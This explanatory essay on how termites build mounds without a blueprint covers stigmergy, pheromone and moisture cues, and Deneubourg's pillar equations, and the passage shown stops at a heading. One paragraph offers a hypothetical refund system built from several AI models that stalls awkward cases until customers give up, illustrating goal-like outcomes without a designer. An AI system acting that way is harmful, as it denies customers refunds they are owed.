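# Termite Mounds and Competence Without Comprehension: How They Are Built, and What They Show About Goals

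## Termites, mounds and the question of the plan

Termites are social insects, closely related to cockroaches, that live in colonies of a few hundred to several million. Zoologists have described about 3,000 species. Some build mounds of soil, and the largest mounds, on the African savannah, stand 5 to 7 metres high and keep the air around the colony steadily warm and humid as the weather outside changes. The workers that build them are blind and only a few millimetres long. Nobody has found a plan of the mound in the workers or the queen. Structures that suit their inhabitants this well normally have an architect, but as far as anyone can tell, termite mounds do not, which is why they interest philosophers as well as zoologists.

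### The colony and its mound

The best-studied builders belong to *Macrotermes*, a genus of Africa and south-eastern Asia. A mature colony has a queen, a king, soldiers, and workers of two sizes, called major and minor workers. According to the journalist Lisa Margonelli's *Collective Mind in the Mound* (2014), a typical Namibian colony has a million or two termites, which together weigh about 15 kilograms and move a quarter of a tonne of soil and several tonnes of water in a year. The queen is the size of a human finger and lays an egg about every three seconds. She does not direct the colony, and the entomologist Eugene Marais described her to Margonelli as "really a slave".

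*Macrotermes* also farms fungus. Workers carry chewed grass and wood home in their guts and deposit it, half digested, on spongy structures called fungus combs. There a *Termitomyces* fungus breaks down the tough plant fibre that the termites cannot digest alone, and the termites then eat both the fungus and the softened plant matter. Termites have farmed this way for some 62 million years, according to Seymour, Korb and colleagues (2023), in *Need for shared internal mound conditions by fungus-growing Macrotermes does not predict*. The fungus grows well only in nearly saturated air and within a temperature range of a few degrees. In savannah nests of *Macrotermes bellicosus*, the temperature stays at about 30°C and varies by less than 2°C over the day and the year.

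Writers often use "mound" and "nest" interchangeably. Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues (2025), in *Termite mound architecture and climate control*, use "mound" for the large structure above ground and "nest" for the part where the queen lives, along with the fungus if the species keeps one. In *Macrotermes michaelseni*, the species studied in most of the Namibian research, the nest lies a metre or two below the mound and holds the queen's cell, the brood chambers and the fungus combs. A network of air passages rises above it, some running up the middle and others just beneath the surface. The outer wall looks solid but is full of fine pores. Hardly any termites live in the upper part. The physiologist J. Scott Turner, who has studied these mounds for decades, calls them "accessory organs of gas exchange". Other species have no underground part and live in the core of the mound.

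Zachariah, Das and colleagues (2017) point out in *Building mud castles* that a termite mound stands about a thousand times higher than a termite is long. A human building on that scale would be about 1.7 kilometres tall. A mound may also be far older than its residents. Some *Macrotermes* queens live for a couple of decades, but researchers have found mounds more than 2,000 years old. Colonies abandon mounds and later ones move in, so no single colony, let alone a single worker, is present for the whole construction of such a mound.

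Termites build all of this from pellets. Zachariah and colleagues found that workers of *Odontotermes obesus*, an Indian mound-builder, make them by mixing soil with saliva and possibly excretions. The secretions act as cement and make the soil roughly ten times stronger. A major worker's pellet weighs about 17% as much as the worker, and a minor worker's about 9%. If *Macrotermes* pellets are about the same size as the Indian ones, which are less than a cubic millimetre, then moving a quarter of a tonne of soil a year takes well over a hundred million trips, each ending with a worker putting down its pellet.

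### One worker's trip

In the rainy season, when water has seeped into the lower levels, a major worker of *M. michaelseni* picks up a crumb of wet soil there, about a quarter water by weight, and works it into a pellet. It carries the pellet up, probably along a scent trail laid by other workers, to a building site on the outside of the mound. Moisture from the mound and the fresh soil keeps the air at the site damp, but half a centimetre beyond the rim of the new soil the air is nearly as dry as the open savannah. The worker keeps testing the air ahead with its antennae, and at that edge it stops, feels about for a suitable spot and drops the pellet. A video in CBI Toulouse's *Typical nest architectures that emerge from the termites' construction behavior* shows a termite of another species pressing its pellet into place with a screwing movement of the head. The movement is so distinctive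 that observers find the drop first and then rewind the film to see where the pellet came from.

When a second worker arrives, the first pellet is wet and giving off vapour, so the damp air reaches slightly further out than before. The second worker walks a little further before it meets dry air and drops its own pellet. The two workers need never have met. On a windy day, the same behaviour closes the opening instead of extending it, because the wind strips away the damp air and the workers drop their pellets sooner.

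This account is a hypothesis that Bardunias, Calovi and colleagues (2020) propose in *The extension of internal humidity levels beyond the soil surface facilitates mound expansion in Macrotermes*, based on humidity readings from Namibian mounds and building tests in the laboratory. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, write that biologists still have no consensus on which stimuli guide the builders, and they favour a somewhat different cue. Both accounts include the same basic trip, in which a worker picks up material, carries it and drops it, and the next worker meets the changed spot.

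Biologists call this stigmergy, a form of coordination in which the trace of one action prompts the next, by the same worker or another. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in the 1950s to describe termite building. According to Facchini and colleagues, what a termite meets at a spot, such as the shape of a growing pillar or a smell, raises or lowers the probability that it will pick up or drop a pellet there. These probabilities have to differ between digging sites and building sites, since a colony that dug and built in the same places would undo its own work.

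Termites communicate indirectly through stigmergy, but they also communicate directly by touching each other, laying scent trails and drumming on the nest. American Scientist's *Climate Control in Termite Mounds* (2026) describes them as building "without any planning or direct communication with one another", and the claim about communication is too strong. Oberst, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel*, hypothesize that vibrations matter for construction as well as for alarm.

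A template is a pattern already present in the surroundings that shows builders where to work. In the trip above, it is the boundary between damp and dry air. A template differs in principle from a trace, because a worker can follow a humidity boundary that no other worker made. The two are hard to distinguish in the mound, where every wet pellet shifts the boundary. *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot* classifies the humidity mechanism as mainly a template, with a smaller stigmergic part because new material has to touch the old.

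The shifting boundary is also an example of positive feedback, in which a change makes more change of the same kind more likely. Damp soil lets damp air spread outwards, so termites place the next load of damp soil further out. In the robot study, construction kept advancing only while each deposit brought water with it. Stigmergy can also produce negative feedback. Zachariah and colleagues cut a hole in a mound and filmed the repair. Workers laid pellets all the way round the edge, and the small pellets of the minor workers were scattered among the large ones, a mixture that packs tightly. They suggest that workers of one size drop their pellets into the gaps left by the other size. If so, each pellet that fills a gap makes another pellet in that spot less likely.

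### What a blueprint would be

A blueprint is a stored description of the finished structure that guides the building. A builder with a blueprint compares the structure so far with the blueprint and works on the difference. It needs some idea of where it is in the structure, and it can tell when the job is done. The worker in the example needs none of this. It responds to the air in front of its antennae, and would respond the same way if the mound behind it were half the size or the wrong shape.

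That shows only that a single trip doesn't require a blueprint. Species also differ reliably in what they build, which is harder to explain without one. *M. michaelseni* raises spires 2 to 3 metres high, while *M. natalensis*, which lives alongside it in southern Africa and looks almost identical, builds squat mounds under a metre. Each species may inherit its own plan, but Carey, Calovi and colleagues (2019) looked for a simpler explanation in *Differential construction response to humidity by related species of mound-building termites*. They put groups of 35 workers on a flat plate with a supply of wet soil underneath and let them build for four hours. At about 80% relative humidity, the species did not differ significantly. At about 40%, *M. michaelseni* moved less soil and spread it over a smaller area. *M. michaelseni* may therefore avoid dry air more readily. If so, it would keep to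 the moist air rising from the mound and build upwards, while *M. natalensis* could build outwards.

Carey and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown how behavior in a four-hour test leads to a whole mound. The sample is also small, at nine trials per condition. Still, the experiment shows a clear alternative to a blueprint. The two species presumably differ in something they inherit, but that could be their sensitivity to dry air, which doesn't specify the shape of a spire. The mound's shape also varies within a species. *M. bellicosus* builds smooth, thick-walled mounds in forest and ridged, thin-walled ones in open savannah, so any inherited plan would have to include instructions for different sites.

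### Why the mound looks designed

A termite dries out quickly, and many animals eat it. A million termites and their fungus also use a great deal of oxygen and give off carbon dioxide. The mound deals with all of these problems at once. Oberst and colleagues cite measurements of up to 1.8 megapascals for the strength of the outer shell in *O. obesus*, enough for a square centimetre to bear about 18 kilograms, and they suggest that this may deter diggers such as aardvarks and pangolins. *Bi-layered architecture facilitates high strength and ventilation in nest mounds of fungus-farming termites* describes a strong core inside a porous outer layer, with a margin of safety against collapse under the mound's own weight far above what engineers allow for most buildings. In the main conduits of three Namibian mounds, Bardunias and colleagues measured a relative humidity of about 93%. Karibi-Botoye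 and colleagues report that nest temperatures vary by 0 to 4°C in a day when the air outside varies by as much as 20°C. The wall that keeps predators out also lets gas through its pores, and sun and wind help move the air within the mound.

An engineer who designed a termite mound would deserve credit for meeting conflicting demands, since thick walls hold heat but also trap carbon dioxide. So people naturally look for a designer.

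### Three questions in one sentence

Karibi-Botoye told American Scientist that "the termites change the structure to adapt to changing temperatures," explaining why large mounds turn from a cathedral shape into a dome when it gets very cold. This is a reasonable summary of the biology, but it combines three questions that have separate answers.

To explain what guides each worker, we need to list the cues it responds to and how it responds to each. The candidate cues are moisture, the shape of the surface, scent, touch and crowding. Experimenters can vary one of these at a time and watch what the workers do.

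If workers respond only to damp air, that would explain where they put the soil, but not why following that rule produces a mound that shelters and ventilates the nest, when so many other rules would produce a useless heap. Biologists explain this by natural selection. Zachariah and colleagues note that how well an animal's structure works affects how many offspring its builders leave. Colonies whose workers happened to respond in ways that produced sound mounds founded more new colonies, and the responses spread. This explanation is about the past, and no termite building a mound today needs to know it.

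The finished mound might be a goal of the individual worker, of the colony as a whole, or of nothing at all. Even the fungus is a candidate. Turner speculates that it sends the termites chemical signals, and likes to tell people that the mound "may actually be a fungus-built structure".

People who agree about which cues termites respond to can still disagree completely about the termites' goals. A worker could have a perfect mental picture of a mound and use it to build one that suffocates the colony. And even if workers respond only to local cues such as damp air, someone could still ask, as Turner has for years, whether the colony has a collective mind with its own plan.

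Competence is the ability to do something well, with or without understanding it, and comprehension is understanding what one is doing and why it works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett considers termites an example of great competence with almost no comprehension.

The same questions arise for a composite AI system, meaning one made of several AI models, agents or services whose combined work produces the outcome. Suppose an online shop uses such a system to handle refunds. One model reads and sorts the customer's message, another checks the order against the returns policy, a third writes the reply, and a scoring service picks out the cases that must wait for a member of staff. Awkward cases wait so long that most of those customers give up, and the shop saves money. From outside, the system seems to be trying to wear people down. Each model, though, is guided by its own input and training.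 The savings may have lasted because a manager compared several set-ups and kept the cheapest without asking why it was cheap. The savings alone do not show whether any model, the manager or the system as a whole was aiming to wear customers down.

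## The view that marked soil guides the builders

The oldest detailed account of what guides a worker is that termites scent the soil they handle, and the scent attracts more workers with more soil. Biologists call this supposed scent the cement pheromone, a pheromone being a chemical that one animal gives off and that changes the behaviour of others of its species. In the usual version, the scent spreads through the air from fresh soil and draws workers to the site, and where it is strong enough, it makes a loaded worker drop its pellet. Nobody has identified the chemical. The case for it rests on experiments with captive workers and on mathematics that shows how much building a single scent could organise.

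### What Grassé saw

In a 1959 paper on *Cubitermes* and *Bellicositermes* (an older name for *Macrotermes*), Grassé described how workers rebuilt when he put them in a Petri dish with some loose soil. The workers first explored the dish, then began to drop pellets, apparently anywhere. For some time the pellets' positions were unrelated to one another, but eventually several pellets ended up stuck together. This clump attracted the workers far more than single pellets did, and they piled soil on it until it became a pillar or a thin wall, depending on its initial shape.

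The workers then joined pillars that stood close together with arches, but stopped building a lone pillar at a certain height. Later they filled the gaps between arches and made chambers. Grassé called the two stages the uncoordinated and the coordinated phase, and he found that groups with too few workers never built anything, as Deneubourg (1977) recounts in *Application de l'ordre par fluctuations à la description de certaines étapes*.

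The obvious difference between the two phases was in the soil, since the workers were the same and no leader had appeared. Grassé concluded that the work itself guided the termites' rebuilding, and he introduced the term stigmergy for this process.

Theraulaz and Bonabeau (1999), in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, explain why Grassé's idea mattered so much to biologists at the time. One school treated the colony as a superorganism, whose own laws explained what its members did. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler, a member of this school, eventually called the colony's unity "at present inexplicable". The French biologist Etienne Rabaud took the opposite view, that each insect works as if it were alone and any coordination exists only in the observer's mind. Grassé could agree with Rabaud that workers pay little attention to one another and still explain why their work fits together,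 because each worker responds to what the others have left behind.

The clearest evidence that unfinished work can direct a builder comes from a solitary wasp, *Paralastor*, which builds a curved mud funnel over its nest hole in five stages, always in the same order. In 1978 Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel just after the wasp had finished the third stage. The hole resembled the one over which a wasp normally starts a funnel. The wasp inspected the damage several times and then built a second funnel on top of the first. A builder that compared its work with a picture of the finished nest would presumably have patched the hole. Theraulaz and Bonabeau add that a wasp that can't tell its own mud from another wasp's could equally continue the other's work, which is the mechanism Grassé proposed for termites.

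None of this requires a scent. Grassé allowed for several kinds of cue, and Oberst and colleagues note that in 1954 he listed responses to the environment and to nestmates alongside the traces of earlier work. But touch alone does not easily explain how a blind worker some distance away in the dish finds the one clump worth adding to, whereas a smell would.

### Bruinsma and the queen's chamber

The fullest experimental case for scent comes from Bruinsma (1979), in *An analysis of building behaviour of the termite Macrotermes subhyalinus (Rambur)*. Bruinsma studied how workers of this African species build a chamber of soil around their queen. He concluded that three scents are involved: a building pheromone from the queen, a trail pheromone that workers lay as they walk, and a cement pheromone from the building site.

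The trail and cement scents give a loaded worker a direction, and the queen's scent gives it a distance from her. Her scent weakens as it spreads, so any given strength occurs at roughly the same distance from her body all the way round. Workers that drop soil within a certain range of strengths therefore put it in a band around her, which becomes the wall. Her scent is a template, like the edge of damp air, except that its source is a living animal. A queen that swells and gives off more scent would push the band outwards, so the chamber could grow with her without any worker measuring her.

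Bruinsma saw that loaded workers oriented steadily towards a building site before and while they cemented their pellets. He took this as convincing evidence that a pheromone comes from the site. Touch also mattered, since small spheres placed in the arena helped to set off building. This agreed with earlier work by the zoologist A. M. Stuart on the effect of bumps in a surface. In Bruinsma's account, the smells and the feel of solid objects together make workers pick up, carry and drop soil.

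Bruinsma agreed with Grassé about stigmergy but not about the random start. In his arenas, workers dropped the first pellets along the edge of a scent trail. Stuart had also reported that building did not begin at random. If the first clumps form along trails, the colony doesn't have to wait for chance to produce a clump from which a pillar can start.

Bruinsma pointed to two factors that make building stop. The trail and cement scents are short-lived, so a neglected site soon stops attracting workers. Building also exhausts the workers, who lost between 20 and 40% of their fresh weight over successive bouts and always stopped building if Bruinsma kept them from drinking.

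He found that week-old soil drew as strong a response as fresh soil, which is hard to explain if the scent is short-lived. He replied that wetter soil gives off more scent, so old soil could still attract workers as long as it was damp. That may be right, but scent and wetness would then rise and fall together, and an experimenter who saw workers gather at damp soil couldn't tell which one they were responding to. The limit on building adds to this difficulty, since workers that lose so much weight and must drink to continue are probably carrying a good deal of water into the walls.

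Bruinsma described the study as "little more than a first survey", but it is strong evidence that something given off at a building site orients workers, and that the queen's scent helps determine where they build the wall of her chamber. The evidence that workers add a special substance to the soil is weaker.

### Deneubourg's equations

Deneubourg asked whether Grassé's hypotheses, if true, would be enough on their own to turn a uniform floor with scattered workers into a set of pillars. He said he was not judging whether the hypotheses were biologically correct, and that his model was only qualitative because measurements were lacking.

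He borrowed the idea of "order by fluctuations" from the physical chemist Ilya Prigogine. In any large system, quantities fluctuate around their averages. These fluctuations usually die out, but if matter or energy keeps flowing through the system and its parts affect one another strongly enough, a fluctuation can grow until the system settles into a new pattern. In a dish of termites, the flow consists of workers arriving with soil, and the parts affect one another through scent.

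The model tracks three quantities at each point *r* along a line and each time *t*: the density of workers carrying soil (C), the amount of deposited soil that still holds scent (P), and the amount of scent in the air (H). Three equations give their rates of change.

∂P/∂t = k₁C − k₂P

∂H/∂t = k₂P − k₄H + D_H ∂²H/∂r²

∂C/∂t = Φ − k₁C + D ∂²C/∂r² − γ ∂/∂r(C ∂H/∂r)

In the first equation, k₁C is the rate at which loaded workers put down soil. Each worker does so at a fixed rate, so twice as many loaded workers at a spot put down soil there twice as fast. The term k₂P is the rate at which soil loses its scent.

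Scent that leaves the soil enters the air, so k₂P appears again in the second equation with the opposite sign. The term k₄H is scent that breaks down or drifts out of the dish. The last term is diffusion, the spread of scent from where there is more of it to where there is less, and D_H measures how fast it spreads.

In the third equation, Φ is the steady supply of newly loaded workers. The term k₁C removes those that have just dropped their soil and are therefore no longer carrying any. The term with D describes aimless wandering, which evens out crowds just as diffusion evens out smells. The final term is the interesting one. Workers walk up the scent, and the number that do so depends on how many are there (C) multiplied by how steeply the scent rises (∂H/∂r). The coefficient γ measures how strongly scent attracts them. (Deneubourg writes this term with a plus sign and makes γ negative,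 which comes to the same thing.)

Scent affects workers only through this last term, by attracting them. They drop soil at the same rate wherever they are, so the model needs only the first of the cement pheromone's two supposed effects.

### Why a uniform floor breaks up

One solution of the equations is a uniform floor, with C = Φ/k₁, H = Φ/k₄ and P = Φ/k₂ everywhere. The scent is equally strong in every direction, so workers have no gradient to follow and drop soil evenly. This corresponds to Grassé's uncoordinated phase. The equations also determine what happens when chance puts a few extra loaded workers at regular intervals along the line, making a faint ripple.

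Call the extra workers δC, and let q be 2π divided by the distance between neighbouring crests. The extra workers drop extra soil, the soil gives off extra scent, and the scent settles at

δH = k₁δC / (k₄ + D_H q²).

The extra scent then draws in workers at a rate of γ(Φ/k₁)q²δH. Meanwhile the crest loses workers at a rate of (k₁ + Dq²)δC, because they drop their soil or wander off. The ripple grows if the gain is larger than the loss, which works out as

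γΦq² > (k₁ + Dq²)(k₄ + D_H q²).

Whether any ripple can satisfy this depends on the spacing of its crests. If they are very close together, q is large, and wandering and diffusion smear them out before they can build up. If they are very far apart, q is small and the scent slopes so gently that workers drop their soil before they get to a crest. The ripple most likely to grow has a spacing between these extremes, and it starts to grow when γ passes a critical value:

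γ_c = (√(k₄D) + √(k₁D_H))² / Φ.

At that point the distance between pillars is 2π(D·D_H/k₁k₄)^¼. Here √(D/k₁) is roughly how far a worker wanders before it drops its load, and √(D_H/k₄) is roughly how far the scent spreads before it disappears. The spacing is about six times the geometric mean of those two distances. No worker measures this spacing or, as Deneubourg stresses, needs to. A growing pillar draws loaded workers away from the ground around it, which leaves too few there to start another.

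Worker density appears in the formula as Φ, which is in the denominator, so doubling the number of loaded workers arriving halves the attraction needed, γ_c. With too few workers, γ_c is higher than the attraction they actually feel, so every ripple fades and the uncoordinated phase never ends. Deneubourg connected this with the small groups that Grassé had seen fail to build. Theraulaz and Bonabeau explained that when workers pass too seldom, the scent of one pellet is gone before the next worker comes by.

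In this model, the rate k₂ at which soil loses its scent cancels out of the condition for pillars to form. So soil that held its scent for a week would not stop pillars from forming, but it would affect how fast they formed.

Deneubourg also simulated the equations on a ring of 100 points. The values he chose put γ almost exactly at the threshold, where the formula gives a spacing of a third of the ring. The resulting peaks were less than half a per cent above the average. He noted that they were small and expected larger ones further from the threshold. Beyond the threshold, the same space can hold different numbers of pillars, depending on chance differences at the start.

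### A chance lead between two sites

A much cruder example, with invented numbers, shows the same feedback without calculus. Suppose workers carrying pellets choose between two sites, A and B. Each pellet adds one unit of scent to its site, and half the scent at each site disappears before the next round. When the sites smell equally strong, workers divide evenly. When A has more scent than B, A's share of the workers rises by one percentage point for each extra unit, and B's share falls by the same amount.

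In this example, 50 loaded workers arrive in each round. There is no scent in the first round, and by chance 27 pellets land at A and 23 at B, so A leads by 4 units. In the second round A gets 54% of the workers, so the pellets again divide 27 to 23. Half of the old lead survives (2 units) and the new pellets add 4, so A now leads by 6. With only 20 workers per round, A also starts with a lead of 4 if the first pellets happen to fall 12 to 8. The table gives average results for both groups.

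| Round | Pellets at A and B, 50 workers | A's lead in scent | Pellets at A and B, 20 workers | A's lead in scent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 and 23 | 4 | 12 and 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 27 and 23 | 6 | 10.8 and 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 29.5 and 20.5 | 13.5 | 10.6 and 9.4 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 35.1 and 14.9 | 30.4 | 10.5 and 9.5 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 47.8 and 2.2 | 68.3 | 10.4 and 9.6 | 1.9 |

With 50 workers, the lead grows by half in every round, and from the ninth round on all of them go to A. With 20 workers, the lead shrinks by a tenth each round, even though the small group started with a more uneven split. The lead grows only with more than 25 workers. Site A was no better a place for a pillar than site B, and the 50 workers would have ended up at B if the first round had gone the other way.

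### From pillars to chambers and floors

Deneubourg's model assumes a uniform floor, but real building sites are never uniform, and he pointed out that the queen broke the uniformity even in Grassé's dishes. In *The Emergence of Pillars, Walls, and Royal Chambers in Termite Nests*, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues added some of the missing features to his equations. They included an air stream that carries the scent one way, a net movement of workers in one direction, a trail that sustains itself, and a queen who constantly gives off pheromone. When the queen's scent served as a template, pillars formed only within a certain range of her, so the equations produced a version of Bruinsma's royal chamber.

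Ladley and Bullock (2005), in *The role of logistic constraints in termite construction of chambers and tunnels*, replaced the equations with individual termites simulated in three dimensions. Neither the termites nor the scent could pass through walls, and the structure had to hold together, limits that earlier models had mostly left out. Pillars still formed around an artificial queen, and Ladley and Bullock also simulated walls, tunnels and tunnel intersections.

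According to Hill and Bullock (2015), in *Modelling the Role of Trail Pheromone in the Collective Construction*, Bruinsma's termites needed both trail scent and cement scent to make pillars, while the earlier simulations had made pillars with cement scent alone. Hill and Bullock built a new model to study the trail's role. A successful simulation shows that a mechanism would be enough to make pillars, but real termites may need something else or something more.

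The most ambitious of these models, published by Alex Heyde, L. Mahadevan and colleagues in 2021, concerns *Apicotermes lamani*, an African termite whose nest is a stack of evenly spaced floors joined by ramps. Some ramps are straight and others spiral like those in a multi-storey car park. Harvard's *Constructing termite turrets without a blueprint* describes how the researchers CT-scanned two nests and measured the spacing and arrangement of the floors and ramps. They then wrote equations for mud, termites and pheromone, treating the termites collectively as a kind of fluid that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Air carries the pheromone, which prompts the termites to move mud, and the mud changes the pheromone's path. The equations contain no instructions to make floors or ramps, but their solutions include floors and both kinds of ramp, with statistics that agree with those of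 the scanned nests.

They measured only finished architecture, in two nests of one species. A scan of dried mud doesn't record the pheromone or the workers' response to it, so the model assumes both. In models of this type, the distance between repeated structures depends partly on how fast the pheromone spreads and decays, and nobody can measure those rates for an unidentified substance. The model's agreement with the spacing of floors is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. An earlier simulation by Lijie Guo, Guy Theraulaz and colleagues had already produced the same kinds of ramp in a different way. *Can we identify general architectural principles that impact the collective behaviour* describes that simulation, in which termites carry soil from the floor of a gallery to its ceiling under rules that the researchers adapted from a model of ants.

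The ant model comes from *Stigmergic construction and topochemical information shape ant nest architecture* (Khuong, Gautrais and colleagues, 2016), which combined experiments and modelling on the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*. The researchers put 500 ants in a large dish with a thin layer of soil. According to National Geographic's *Ants write architectural plans into the walls of their buildings*, the ants were raising pillars about ten millimetres apart within a few hours, and once the pillars reached a certain height, the ants added soil to the sides to make caps, arches and finally roofs. The model has two rules: one is stigmergic, and the other uses the ant's own body as a template. By changing only how fast the pheromone evaporates, the researchers could reproduce the nests of three *Lasius* species. This is probably the best support for marked soil in any insect, because the model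 is based on experiments with the animals it describes. But ants are related to wasps and bees, and they evolved nest-building separately from termites.

### What no one has shown

Deneubourg acknowledged that some of his assumptions were simplifications. Real mounds, with some exceptions, are less regular than his pillars, and he thought adding random variation to the model would make it more realistic. The workers in his model could detect any amount of scent, and they dropped soil at the same rate whether or not they were standing on a pile. Modellers can correct such simplifications, and later simulations address several of them.

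The missing measurements are harder to excuse. The theory needs termites to add a substance to their pellets and workers to follow it strongly enough to pass the threshold at the densities found in a nest. Nobody has isolated the substance, so nobody has been able to test whether it attracts builders to clean soil, and nobody knows its values for γ, D_H or k₄. In 1977 Deneubourg suggested using decoys to test how small deposits grow. Mizumoto and Bourguignon (2020), in *Modern termites inherited the potential of collective construction from their common ancestor*, complain that many studies of collective building "rely upon untested assumptions", and they cite four sets of observations that cast doubt on cement pheromone in termites. Since then Facchini and colleagues have found that workers of another species build in predictable places on clay with no added pheromone.

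A second weakness is that Deneubourg's equations could describe moisture as well as scent. The symbol H stands for anything that fresh deposits give off, that spreads through the air and disappears, and that attracts loaded workers. Water vapour from a wet pellet meets the first three conditions. If workers also walk towards damp air, the equations apply unchanged, with P as the soil that is still wet and k₂ as the rate at which it dries. The threshold, the regular spacing and the effect of worker density are the same, so evenly spaced pillars aren't evidence for scent over moisture. An experiment to separate the two needs soil that termites have handled but that has dried out, and wet soil that no termite has touched.

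## The view that moisture and shape guide the builders

A fresh pellet gives off water vapour even if no termite has scented it, and a blind worker can feel the shape of a pile of pellets. Several researchers now argue that moisture and shape explain most of what older accounts attributed to the cement pheromone. Much of their evidence comes from two groups. One, based largely at Harvard, studied *M. michaelseni* in Namibia, on its mounds and in nearby arenas. The other, Facchini and colleagues, studied a wood-feeding South-East Asian species in a laboratory near Paris. The two groups' findings seem to conflict on one basic point, because the Namibian termites worked mostly in hollows while those in the laboratory piled their soil on the tips of pillars.

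### Structure, handled soil and crowds

The South American termite *Procornitermes araujoi*, shown in the CBI Toulouse video, builds a shelter when experimenters release it into a bare arena. Digging in the arena leads to more digging, and dropping soil leads to more dropping. The experimenters tested whether the growing structure or a volatile marking on the soil caused this. They found that the structure was the stronger stimulus, though they also saw indirect signs of chemical marking. They acknowledged that they needed to control evaporation better, which matters because a raised lump of damp soil also loses water quickly.

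Another group filled arenas half with nest soil and half with clean soil, and tracked 100 workers of *M. michaelseni*. The workers spent longer on the nest soil and did more of every kind of building work there, including digging. Biologists call such a stimulus an arrestant because it makes an animal stay where it is. This result weakens the older evidence for a cement pheromone, since workers that stay longer on nest soil will drop more pellets there even if nothing in the soil prompts dropping. Facchini and colleagues add that the workers could be attracted only by a general colony smell.

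Bardunias and colleagues also object that models of the cement pheromone typically leave out the digging that the scent of freshly dropped soil prompts. If the scent prompted digging and building equally, it could not keep the two activities apart.

Green, Bardunias and colleagues (2017), in *Excavation and aggregation as organizing factors in de novo construction by mound-building termites*, concluded that digging organises early construction. They tracked major workers of two *Macrotermes* species in arenas and found that the workers dug at only a few sites, which acted as templates for where they dropped soil. The more termites were already digging at a site, the more likely another was to join them. The researchers' statistical analysis linked this tendency to the digging itself, not to any scent that stimulates dropping. Workers also differed in how readily they dug, according to Professional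 Pest Manager's *Starting a Termite Mound*.

A crowd of digging workers attracts more workers, so a small chance lead at one site can grow. This is the same kind of feedback as scented soil attracting more scented soil. But workers attract others only while they are digging, and this attraction can't explain why the first worker chose that spot.

### Work in hollows

The shape of the surface may guide termites as they build. In *Surface curvature guides early construction activity in mound-building termites* (2019), Calovi, Bardunias and colleagues tested this with a 3D-printed surface that had hollows, bumps and flat areas. They measured curvature, or how sharply a surface bends at a point. A surface can bend differently in different directions, so they averaged the largest and smallest values, k₁ and k₂, to get the mean curvature, H = (k₁ + k₂)/2. They counted hollows as positive and bumps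 as negative, so the two values can cancel to zero at a saddle, which bends up in one direction and down in the other.

The researchers coated the surface with about two millimetres of recently handled nest soil, a quarter water by weight, and put 25 major workers of *M. michaelseni* on it for up to an hour. A hollow is usually low and has sloping sides, so a single set-up couldn't have shown whether curvature, height or slope mattered. They therefore mounted the same surface flat, at 45 degrees and upright, which changed the height and slope of each point but not the curvature. They ran 28 trials with workers from three colonies and compared the first and last five minutes of each film to see where soil had moved.

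In all three orientations, workers moved more soil where the surface was more hollow. Neither height nor slope had a consistent effect. Workers also tended to gather in hollows during the first five minutes, before any digging began, but this was less strongly linked to hollows than soil moving was. Calovi and colleagues therefore think a preference for spending time in hollows doesn't fully explain the work done there. They suggest that the shape of the soil is a longer-lasting record of earlier work than a fading scent could be.

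The image comparison registered any change in the soil, so a new hole and a new heap counted equally. Calovi and colleagues saw by eye that workers dropped most of their soil right beside the places where they dug. The experiment is good evidence about where termites work, but it can't show what makes a loaded worker drop its pellet.

### The edge of the damp air

Air flowing over a surface slows down close to it. This slow layer, the viscous boundary layer, is a few millimetres thick at the scale of a termite, and vapour from a damp surface crosses it mainly by diffusion. Soar, Amador and colleagues (2019), in *Moisture gradients form a vapor cycle within the viscous boundary layer*, studied *M. michaelseni* inside this layer. They passed very dry air slowly over a 24-centimetre trough of damp mound soil, with one end warmer or wetter than the other. They expected the air to take up water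 at one end and return some of it further along, leaving a pocket of saturated air between. In 14 one-hour runs, they recorded the behaviour of an average of 22 workers in the trough. Facchini and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the flow of moisture affects where termites pick up and drop soil.

Bardunias and colleagues found that the air near the top of three Namibian mounds, at 94.2% relative humidity, was slightly damper than the air in the main conduits at the side. New soil on the outside of a mound forms crests with troughs between them. While workers were building, the researchers held sensors in a trough, at the rim of a crest and half a centimetre above the rim. They then repeated the readings with a fan blowing gently across the site at 0.8 metres per second.

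| Position of the sensor | Humidity in still air | Humidity with the fan on |
|---|---|---|
| In the trough between crests | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| At the rim of a crest | 89.4% | 70.6% |
| Half a centimetre above the rim | 61.5% | 50.6% |

In still air, humidity falls by only four percentage points from the trough to the rim, then by 28 more in the next half centimetre. With the fan on, it falls by 23 points before the rim. The wind moves the steep drop from just outside the new soil to just inside it, which is why the damp-air account predicts that the same worker behaviour extends a tunnel on a calm night and closes it on a windy day.

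The researchers then tried keeping the air damp. They fixed pairs of plastic cups over open building sites on the three mounds and left them for 12 hours overnight. One cup in each pair was whole, and the other had a hole and two long slits that let vapour out. Workers moved an average of 77 grams of soil (dry weight) into the whole cups and 41 grams into the vented ones. The difference is large and consistent, but a whole cup also traps carbon dioxide and colony smell and keeps out moving air.

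To test the effect of humidity alone, Bardunias and colleagues used the kind of chamber in which Carey and colleagues had compared two species, again for four hours, at either about 80% or about 40% humidity. Workers moved an average of 6.8 grams of soil in the damp air and 4.9 grams in the dry air, and they covered a larger area in the damp air. Colonies differed a great deal. In the statistical model, humidity alone accounted for about 14% of the variation in the weight of soil moved, and humidity and colony together accounted for 79%.

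These results helped to settle an old dispute about whether dry air makes termites build. In the 1950s the American entomologist Alfred Emerson thought it did, but P. E. Howse reported in 1966 that building slows down as the air dries. Bardunias and colleagues suggest that dry air blocks a worker's path rather than directly making it drop its pellet. The blocked worker then feels about for a lump or a dip and leaves the pellet there. On this view, damp air determines how far the worker can go, and touch, which can't attract it from a distance, determines exactly where it leaves the pellet. A simple preference for the wettest place would not work as well, because the base of a crest can be wetter than its rim, so workers would thicken the base without extending the crest.

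Still, neither the cups nor the chamber tested the central claim directly, because both measured how much soil workers moved and not whether individual pellets landed at the edge of the damp air. The workers in the chamber also had a reason to dig, since they tended to hide in the wet soil under the building plate and had to bring some of it up to make room. Dry air should have given them more reason to hide, yet they moved less soil, which suggests that the dryness held them back.

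### A robot that follows one cue

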